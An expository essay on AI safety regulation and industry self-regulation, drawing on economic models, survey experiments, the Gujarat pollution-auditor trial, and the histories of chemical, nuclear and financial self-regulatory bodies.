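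Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, consider a dominant company with many small competitors. A measure that raises everyone's costs can benefit the dominant company if the market price rises by more than the company's average cost does. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors at almost no cost to the company that wanted it. The dominant company can benefit even if its competitors stay in business, because they produce less when their costs rise, which lets it immediately raise its price or market share.

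Their condition for the dominant company to profit is

(rise in rivals' marginal cost) / (rise in own average cost) > 1 + (*e*/*f*)/(1 − *m*)

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and *m* is the dominant company's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy *e*% less and the small competitors produce *f*% more. If the dominant company has half the market and *e* equals *f*, its rivals' costs must rise more than three times as much as its own for it to benefit. A company that has already paid for its safety work may face no further cost, and then any increase in its rivals' costs is enough. But if customers can easily switch to something the law doesn't cover, the price hardly rises and the advantage disappears.

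A market with two companies makes the choice between a law and voluntary action clearer. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, uses one to explain why some companies support climate legislation that raises their own costs. In the formula from Kennard's proofs, slightly rewritten, a company's profit is

(*A* + *r* − 2*l*)²/9

where *A* measures the size of the market, *l* is what safety adds to the leader's cost per unit and *r* is what it adds to the rival's. Take *A* = 12 and *l* = 1 as an illustration. If neither company pays for safety, the leader earns 16. If the leader pays and the rival doesn't, it earns 11.1. A law that costs the rival 1.5 per unit gives the leader 14.7, and one that costs the rival 3 gives it 18.8.

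The leader therefore prefers a law to an industry without safety measures only if *r* is more than twice *l*. But it prefers a law to paying for safety alone whenever *r* is greater than zero. A developer that intends to do the safety work anyway, even out of conviction, gains from a law that makes its rivals do it too. The formula doesn't include any safety premium the leader might earn by acting alone. Such a premium would make a law less attractive.

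Kennard tested the argument on a 2009 bill to cap American carbon emissions and found that companies whose competitors expected high costs were significantly more likely to lobby for it. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which got much of its electricity from hydroelectric dams, supported the bill, while its competitor Noranda, whose only American smelter depended on a coal-burning utility, opposed it.

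Voluntary action can help to bring about such a law. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and profit margins were low. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later governments tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on these chemicals, to phase them out completely by 2000. DuPont benefited most because it was well ahead in developing substitutes. Lyon explains that DuPont's promise credibly signaled to regulators that a phase-out was affordable. He thinks the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition, but he doesn't expect this to hold for every rule a leading company supports.

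The signal can also discourage companies from acting early. In Maxwell's *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, a company with low compliance costs may do little voluntarily to blend in with its industry. If it did more, regulators would learn that its costs were low and might enforce a later law more strictly against it. An AI developer that has found a cheap way to test its models has a similar reason to keep quiet about it.

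The effect of a safety requirement on competition also depends on the kind of cost it imposes. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concerns costs that rise with output. An AI safety test costs about the same however many customers use the model, so it adds little to the cost of serving one more customer. A law requiring the test would help a leading developer mainly by driving out smaller rivals or discouraging new ones from entering.

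### A weak law that reduces safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak safety law can make AI products less safe. In their model, a "generalist" develops a general-purpose AI model and a "specialist" adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. The generalist first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist can add to both, then sells the product and shares the revenue with the generalist. The law may set a minimum level of safety for either company or both, with strict penalties for falling short.

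In the paper's main example, revenue equals performance plus safety, and the two companies split it equally. Improving either quality by some amount costs the square of that amount. Without a law, each company adds 0.25 to safety, because any further increase would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

A law that requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4 reduces its safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because it displaces safety work that the generalist was paying for voluntarily. Under the law, the specialist must bring the product to 0.4 even if the generalist contributes nothing. By contributing nothing, the generalist loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so it is better off leaving all the safety work to the specialist.

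A minimum of 0.3 would not have this effect, because the generalist would lose more revenue than it saved. In the example, safety falls for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, unless it is so high that the companies abandon the product.

Regulating the generalist alone never backfires in the model, and regulating both companies at suitable levels can increase both their profits. Because the companies share revenue, each does less safety work than would be best for them jointly, as in Tsoy's supply chain. If the law requires a safety level of 0.3 from the generalist and 0.6 from the finished product, safety rises to 0.6 and each company's profit rises from 0.375 to about 0.398. An informal promise could not achieve this, because the specialist would profit by doing less once the generalist had done its share. A generalist may therefore support a law that restricts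 its own conduct, even if it has no rival that the law would burden.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general form, if both companies would invest in safety and performance without a law, some weak safety minimum backfires. Some laws still backfired in 49,686 simulated games where the companies could bargain over how to divide the revenue after learning what the law required.

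The result depends on the specialist being able to do the safety work that the generalist left undone. A medical software company could probably filter out bad medical advice, but it might be unable to remove a general model's knowledge of biological weapons. The proofs also cover only one specialist, so they do not show how competition between specialists would change the outcome.

### Promises with penalties

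A regulator can also be too strict, especially before anyone knows how dangerous a technology is. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety promise.

In one model, two developers race over many rounds. Each either takes precautions, which cost money and take time, or skips them and moves faster. Every round brings some income, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. Finishing first brings a large prize, which the two split if they finish together. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers in a population of 100 tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others.

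In the main example, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Two careless developers earn prizes 1.5 times as quickly as two careful ones, but lose them if there is a disaster. If the risk of disaster is below one-third, the careless pair still earns more on average. Above about 78%, careless developers lose so much to disasters that caution spreads without intervention. Between these levels, all developers would earn more if all were careful, but carelessness spreads because a careless developer beats a careful one to the prize.

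Han's team sees a need for intervention only in this middle range. If developers can punish every careless rival at little loss to themselves, they also suppress risk-taking in low-risk races, where it benefits them, which the paper calls over-regulation. If they lose a lot by punishing, carelessness remains common in much of the middle range.

With binding promises, two developers may agree to take precautions, and one that breaks the agreement faces a penalty that slows it down. Either its partner or an outside institution can impose the penalty, though a partner that does so slows itself down too. A developer that refuses the agreement faces no penalty. When partners do the punishing, there are five strategies:

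- Promise, keep the promise and punish a partner that breaks it.
- Promise and keep the promise, but never punish.
- Promise and cheat.
- Refuse to promise and openly skip precautions.
- Refuse to promise but take precautions anyway.

Developers that follow either of the first two strategies skip precautions when their rival refuses to promise. A developer therefore cannot overtake such a rival by refusing, which gives it a reason to promise.

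When the risk is low, developers that openly take risks dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, developers that keep promises and punish cheats dominate, and at higher risks most developers take precautions without promising to. The pattern is similar when an institution imposes the penalties. In each case developers mostly do what is best for them as a group, and nobody has to estimate the risk in advance to decide whom to punish. But the system works less well when enforcement is weak. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers continue to promise and cheat.

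In the model by Han and colleagues, developers choose whether to make a safety commitment, but they face a penalty if they make one and break it. The voluntary commitments AI developers usually announce carry no formal penalty, so the model gives little reason to expect developers to keep them. Han and colleagues suggest making commitments binding through legal contracts, which would not need a new law.

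A larger problem is that disasters in the model hurt only the developer that took the risk. At a 30% risk, two careless developers earn 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times as much as two careful ones, so precautions are undesirable in the model. Even modest harm to outsiders could outweigh that 5% advantage. What Han's team calls over-regulation may simply protect people outside the race.

Real people may also behave less consistently than the five strategies imply. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and to the state of the race. If developers react the same way, a company that is losing the race will find it hardest to keep a safety promise.

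### Telling the motives apart

A developer that pays for safety work may want to forestall a law, burden its rivals or make AI safer. These motives lead to different behaviour in some situations.

| What to observe | Forestalling | Raising rivals' costs | Sincere support |
|---|---|---|---|
| When spending changes | It rises with the threat of a law and falls when the threat passes | It rises where it gives the company a lead in complying | It continues when no law is likely |
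| Position on a binding law | The company opposes it or seeks a weaker one | The company supports it if rivals would pay much more | The company supports it even if it would pay as much as its rivals |
| Kind of safety work | Legislators and voters can see it | Rivals would find it expensive to copy | It includes work that outsiders rarely see |
| Sharing of methods | The company helps others meet a common minimum | The company keeps cheap methods to itself | The company shares methods that make safety cheaper for everyone |
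| Response when rivals catch up | Little change | Support for the law weakens | Little change |

The timing of a company's safety spending helps reveal its motive only when the threat of a law changes for reasons unrelated to the company's safety work. An accident can make both legislators and sincere managers more worried, so higher spending afterwards could reflect either real concern about safety or an attempt to forestall a law. Spending when no law is likely is evidence against forestalling, but it could still reflect commercial interest. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* notes that voluntary agreements with governments often appear without a strong threat of regulation.

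A company's opposition to a law is also ambiguous evidence of its motives. De Bettignies and Robinson describe companies that lobby for bad rules and then profit from behaving responsibly where the rules fall short. Such a company would continue its voluntary work once a better law was no longer a threat, whereas one that only wanted to prevent the law would cut back.

A company's support for a law is better evidence of its motives when its costs under the law are known. The American utility Xcel Energy opposed a renewable-energy requirement that Colorado voters approved in 2004. According to Kennard, it then discovered that the requirement burdened its competitors' older gas plants far more than its own, and in 2007 it joined a campaign for a stricter one. Belief in the policy would not explain why Xcel changed its position after this discovery.

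The two-company formula gives a rough test of whether a developer that supports a law based on its own practices would gain by burdening its rivals. Compared with having no safety measures at all, it would not gain if the law raised its rivals' unit costs by less than twice as much as its own. But this wouldn't show that its support was sincere. It might accept a mild law to avoid a strict one, or want common rules because they relieve everyone of the pressure to race, as Bueno de Mesquita suggests.

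A company's response to proposed amendments can also help show why it backed a bill. If a rival proposes a cheaper test that detects the same dangers, a company that wants to burden its rivals has reason to oppose the change, while one that wants safer AI or relief from competitive pressure should accept it. A company that backed the bill only to avoid tougher regulation would not welcome a stricter test that raised costs equally for everyone. Lobbying records sometimes show which changes a company sought, but a company may also oppose a cheaper test because it doubts that the test works.

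## Experiments on voluntary measures and paid auditors

The forestalling model assumes that people want a law less once an industry has acted voluntarily. Researchers can test this with survey experiments in which they randomly assign people to read different descriptions of what companies are doing, then ask everyone about the same law. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in answers between the groups shows that the descriptions changed people's views.

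People's confidence in voluntary measures may be misplaced. Outside auditors are supposed to guard against this, but the companies they audit often choose and pay them. A field experiment in India tested the effects of changing that arrangement.

### Whether voluntary measures weaken support for a law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

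Including activists and officials makes the result more informative than a poll of voters would be. The activists are the sort of people who would organise a campaign for a law, and officials can decline to act on a proposal even when the public likes it. The researchers reached the activists with help from the conservation organisation Audubon.

If the finding about participation holds for AI, a delay by a single developer would weaken support for a law less than a pledge by all developers. A developer that wanted to forestall regulation would therefore need its rivals to join in, despite their incentive to free-ride.

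People can sensibly accept a weaker voluntary measure when campaigning for a law takes a lot of time and money, so a fall in support for the law doesn't show that companies have fooled them. To show that they were mistaken, an experiment would also have to establish how much protection the voluntary programme provided and how much the law would have added.

Malhotra suggests in an article for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) that companies may use voluntary measures to signal that they are already solving a problem. His example is stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading after sharp price movements and may forestall a tax. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) examines practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and considers the similar hypothesis that support for a law falls because people think the private sector is managing the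 problem adequately.

Voluntary action could also increase support for regulation. A company that adopts a practice shows that it is affordable, as DuPont did when it promised to stop making CFCs, and people may then see less reason to let other companies avoid it. A survey experiment measures the net effect, which may vary with the industry and the kind of measure.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports a nationally representative survey experiment with 1,564 people in Switzerland. The country was holding a national referendum on how its companies should behave abroad, where Swiss law mostly does not apply. About 60% of participants initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

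The Swiss result is consistent with the finding that modest programmes can be enough, because people can believe that companies will carry out even a small programme. This suggests that a limited promise from an AI developer, with outside confirmation, might weaken support for a law more than an ambitious promise that nobody can check.

With support at 60%, a fall of just over ten points would turn a majority into a minority. That could decide a simple majority vote, but most AI laws pass through legislatures, where committees, party leaders and lobbyists also affect the outcome. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, explain that researchers in this field concentrate on public opinion because it has a strong influence. Even so, an experiment that changes opinion by a known amount can't show how much that change affects the chance of a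 law passing.

People also don't usually hear about a voluntary programme in isolation. Campaigners can dispute its value, journalists can investigate it, and an accident can draw attention away from it. An effect measured soon after people read a description may therefore overstate how much a real announcement changes opinion over the months or years a bill takes to pass.

### Public opinion about AI

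Recent studies of AI help show whether these results are likely to apply to AI policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which researchers randomly varied several features of a policy to see how much each one affected people's choices. On average, respondents preferred government to private authority, safety to innovation, and international to national regulation. The preference for safety appeared in every country.

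A developer that hopes to replace regulation therefore faces a public that prefers government control. The experiment asked people to choose among regulatory arrangements but did not test how they respond to news that companies have already acted. Voluntary measures might still forestall regulation, since the Swiss majority also favoured state intervention before hearing about companies' own initiatives.

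Trust in technology companies may affect support for AI regulation less than one would expect. In the seven-country study, the two had no significant association, while people who thought AI was very risky were more supportive of regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) hypothesised that trust in AI companies would reduce support for stronger regulation, but trust had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for perceived risk. This suggests that trust affects support mainly by changing how risky people think AI is.

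These associations come from surveys, so they don't establish what causes support for a law, but they are a reason to think that publicity about safety could backfire as a way of preventing regulation. When a developer announces that it has withheld a dangerous model, people learn that the company was careful, which might make a law seem less necessary, but also that AI is dangerous, which might make a law seem urgent. This is less of a problem for an environmental programme when the public already knows about the pollution.

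*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) varied what people heard about a company's safeguards for the AI itself. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and believing that its largest model had subjective experience. One group heard that the company had safeguards to make the model less likely to suffer, another heard that it had none, and a third heard nothing about safeguards. Among members of the public who heard that there were no safeguards, about 60% gave one of the two most negative answers about the project, compared with 34% of those who heard nothing about safeguards.

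This suggests that people care whether an AI company takes precautions, at least in an unusual case. But the question was whether they supported the company's project, so the answers don't show whether they wanted regulation. Someone who opposes a project may want a law against it, a different manager or a boycott, and someone who approves of a careful company may still want a law for careless ones.

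A direct test would give randomly chosen people news of a developer's safety measures and then ask their views on a specific bill, such as one that requires testing before release. It would also need a group that read about the danger but not the company's response, so that researchers could separate the announcement's reassuring effect from its alarming effect. Varying how many developers took part would show whether the results for environmental programmes also hold for AI.

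### When the audited company chooses the auditor

An outside auditor can make a company's promise credible, but an auditor that depends on the company for work has a reason to please it. If the public believes the auditor anyway, a false report could weaken support for a law as much as a true one.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe this conflict of interest as common to financial auditing, credit ratings and many product standards. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that assessed the same companies, one paid by debt issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

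Their own study took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had been required since 1996 to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate that they had to renew every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

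Low audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or $480 at the researchers' exchange rate. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

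Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' readings at the same places. Auditors reported that 93% of factories complied with the limit on suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 41% did. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance in about 85% of cases and the engineers in 56%.

Many of the auditors' readings for particles fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors did, so some auditors had apparently made clean factories look dirtier than they were. This wouldn't help the client, but it could happen if auditors made up readings to save the cost of measuring. An evaluator can therefore mislead the public without wanting to hide anything, because nobody pays it enough to do the work or checks it closely enough.

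### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment covered 473 factories around two large cities in 2009 and 2010. Researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system, and the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- **Payment:** a central pool paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
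- **Checks:** engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- **Rewards for accuracy:** in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors' reports were 29 percentage points more likely than the engineers' readings to show compliance under the old system, and about 5 points more likely under the new one. Some false reporting remained, as the readings for suspended particles show.

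| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a factory under the new one. Comparing the same firm under both systems reduces the risk that the new system looked more effective than it was because better auditors chose to join it. Auditors' incentives seem to have determined what they reported more than their character or competence did.

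About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the other factories, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They preferred the larger estimate because those factories had histories of violations and other high readings.

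The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions and often remained above the limits. These factories had the most reason to reduce pollution because the regulator warned of closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave factories with moderate violations little reason to clean up.

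The trial can't show which part of the system made auditors honest, or whether taking payment out of the factory's hands would be enough, because the researchers introduced the parts as a package. The only separate evidence concerns the rewards for accuracy, which began a year after the rest. Reported pollution at factories under the new system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. This is consistent with an effect of the rewards, but every auditor in the system became eligible at the same time, so another change at that point could also explain the rise.

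Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and do no better work. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with checks. And an auditor assigned at random might still invent readings if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking them.

A simplified calculation shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an auditor saves *c* by inventing its readings, gains future business worth *v* by pleasing the client, and has a probability *p* of getting caught. Honesty pays if getting caught would cost the auditor more than

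(*c* + *v*)/*p*

The researchers estimated that doing the audit work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it. If the client can also withhold a future audit worth 45,000 rupees, and a false report has a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed 355,000 rupees, or nearly eight audit fees, to deter false reporting. Assigning auditors at random removes the threat of lost business and lowers the required penalty to 130,000 rupees, or about three fees. A reward for accuracy lowers it further. The trial did not measure how much auditors expected to lose, so these penalties are only illustrative.

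### How far the results apply to AI evaluators

The first obstacle to copying the Gujarat system is measurement. Two engineers can sample the same wastewater a few days apart and expect broadly similar results, so a second sample might settle a dispute about the first. No comparable test exists for the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe, and if two competent evaluators disagree about that chance, a third opinion doesn't settle the matter in the same way.

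This makes a poor assessment hard to punish. If the chance of discovery in the illustration fell from 20% to 2%, the penalty needed to keep an auditor honest would rise from 130,000 to 1.3 million rupees, even with random assignment. Few evaluators could pay a penalty of 29 times their fee. A regulator that imposed one might also punish honest evaluators for judgements that turned out to be wrong.

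Other claims about AI are easier to check. A second team could find out whether an evaluator ran the tests it listed, whether repeating them produces the same scores, and whether a developer applied the safeguards in its safety framework before releasing a model. Random checks of such claims would be useful. Rewarding evaluators for accuracy would need more care, because they might concentrate on tests that others can repeat and neglect an open-ended search for unfamiliar dangers.

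Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and each visit took about a day. An embedded evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, and few organisations have the necessary skills. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Longer assignments would preserve expertise but give the auditor and the company more time to grow close.

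An AI evaluator chosen by the developer still has a conflict of interest even if someone else pays it. It needs access to unreleased models and may soften its findings to keep that access. In Gujarat, by contrast, a factory under the new system could not dismiss its auditor to get a better report.

A shared pool for AI evaluations would probably need money from developers. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat study's pool, so factories could not threaten to withhold it. An AI pool would offer similar protection only if developers had to keep paying after an unwelcome report.

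The pollution results also depended on the regulator. Factories had reason to believe it would act on an honest report of severe pollution, since it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them in the year before the study. An evaluator can accurately report a serious danger in an AI model and still change nothing if the developer is free to release the model anyway. Publishing the report might lead customers or investors to put pressure on the developer, but the trial did not test that.

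The audits in Gujarat were compulsory, yet roughly three in ten factories failed to submit one in each year of the trial. The researchers found signs that especially dirty factories in the comparison group were avoiding the audits. Under a voluntary system, the AI developers with the most to hide have the same reason to avoid audits, and no law requires them to take part.

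## What happened in chemicals, nuclear power and finance

A voluntary scheme without audits may attract companies that would avoid an audit. The American chemical industry ran such a scheme in the 1990s, and researchers compared its members with companies that did not join. Nuclear power companies and stockbrokers also fund bodies that police their own industries, but those bodies can seriously harm a member that ignores them.

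### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another.

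Canadian chemical producers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet its duty to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

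Members paid for their own improvements and assessed their own progress in an annual report that the company's chief executive signed. No outside auditor had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. A member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

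A hypothetical example shows why this attracts poor performers. Suppose the reputational benefit of membership is worth $10 million a year to a company, and filing the paperwork costs $1 million. Following the codes costs a clean company $2 million in total, because it already meets most of their requirements, and a dirty company $15 million. If nobody checks, both gain the most, $9 million each, by filing the paperwork and changing nothing.

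If inspectors catch 30% of cheats and expel them before they benefit, cheating is worth $6 million on average. The clean company prefers to comply and gain $8 million, but the dirty one still joins and cheats. To keep the dirty company out, the association would also have to fine the cheats it catches more than $20 million. The scheme attracts the companies that outsiders would least want in it, a problem economists call adverse selection.

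King and Lenox looked for the same pattern in real companies. They used the federal inventory of toxic releases, to which plants above a certain size must report, and followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. In 1990, 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care.

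Members were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than companies with similar plants. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing public attention to them.

The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress, but it is less certain that the programme made them worse. If members simply reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, they would look dirtier by comparison even if they were not. When the researchers controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, members' slower improvement relative to similar companies was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the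 period.

Companies that expected to struggle to cut pollution might have joined to get advice, in which case their slow progress would be weak evidence of the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, political pressure over a New Jersey plant might lead Dow Chemical to join, which would also enrol its Louisiana plant, but the pressure itself would not make the Louisiana plant cleaner.

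Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset almost four years of average decline. One possible reason is that the programme's good reputation protected members from outside pressure.

The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because the method assumes that Dow would not pass a cleaner process from New Jersey to Louisiana. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants. It found no reduction in pollution per employee, and only some of its calculations showed an increase, of 7–9%. Neither version found that the programme made the average plant cleaner.

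Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents than against pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants, found that participation reduced accidents. An explosion is expensive for the company that has it and embarrassing for the whole industry, whereas few people notice a gradual rise in emissions. Members therefore had more reason to follow the safety codes, and to press their peers to do so, than to follow the pollution code.

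The association later strengthened the programme, and outside certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The poor results on pollution therefore come from the earlier version, which had no outside checks. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also cite research, based on the association's once-confidential documents, that describes the earlier version as a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The forestalling model predicts that an industry will try to stave off regulation, but it assumes that the industry actually cleans up.

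### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

Part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards but also told the industry to set and enforce standards of its own. In December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company licensed to run a commercial American reactor has belonged to it since.

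INPO's members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they own. It has a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, according to its own account in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. It does not lobby for nuclear power, because that could make its judgements less credible.

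An INPO inspection team usually had about 20 people, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered in 2011 whether oil companies should copy INPO. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and up to two more on the report. The plant then had to say how it would fix each problem. Since 2021 INPO has tailored its visits more closely to each plant's performance, and it also monitors plants' data between visits.

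This arrangement avoids part of the conflict of interest in the old Gujarat audits, because a plant doesn't hire its own inspectors and its dues go into a common budget. But the industry as a whole still funds INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether this compromises INPO's impartiality, and has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour.

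INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the companies' chief executives and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. Only the 1s are announced at the larger dinner. About 40% of grades were 1s, and 10–15% were 3s or 4s. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but when the oil spill commission reported, INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly because the findings stay private, but the public can't use private grades to judge a plant.

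The grades also affect insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, covers damage at the plants and charges less for sites with better grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would quickly discuss dropping its cover. As of 2011, no company had tried to leave. Unlike the AI insurance that Trout proposes, this policy doesn't cover harm to outsiders.

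People disagree about how much INPO depends on the regulator. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and private peer review, not to federal authority and costly penalties. King and Lenox, drawing on Joseph Rees's history of INPO, emphasise that the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

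The best-known case suggests that INPO's expertise and peer pressure mattered, and so did the NRC's power to close a plant. In December 1984 INPO began reporting serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers were sleeping on the job. Further inspections, meetings and letters did not resolve them. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut. When the owner submitted a restart plan, an INPO panel condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

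American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and over 90% of the time by 2010. The oil spill commission also reported fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. These improvements don't show how much INPO contributed. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says the accident changed nuclear regulation more than any other event, so government rules were changing just as INPO was starting up. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC, attributes part of the rise in output to growing demand for electricity. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

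The absence of another American meltdown is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. If serious accidents still happened on average once every 45 years, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in 45 years. More frequent events, such as emergency shutdowns, are therefore a better measure of it.

INPO also benefits because safety and profit often coincide at a nuclear plant. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Jeff Place, INPO's vice president for industry strategy, put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. A company that follows INPO's advice may earn back the expense of doing so through steadier production, whereas a chemical company that captures toxic emissions often has no extra product to sell.

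It is unclear whether INPO can keep its full coverage as new companies enter the industry. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Place said most of the leading newcomers had joined or were in talks. The NRC's chair justified plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That reasoning is risky if it extends to companies that have not joined INPO, which is responsible for much of that culture.

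### Finance: self-regulation under government supervision

Stockbrokers police themselves under much closer government control. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes adapting this system to AI, and it is also the model for a planned AI industry body. The system grew out of reforms that followed the 1929 stock-market crash. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, and the Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers form associations to regulate themselves under SEC supervision. The main association became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

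FINRA is a private nonprofit that runs largely on fees from its members. It tests brokers' knowledge, inspects firms and writes rules on matters such as how they treat customers. With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after inviting public comment, and can also amend the rules itself.

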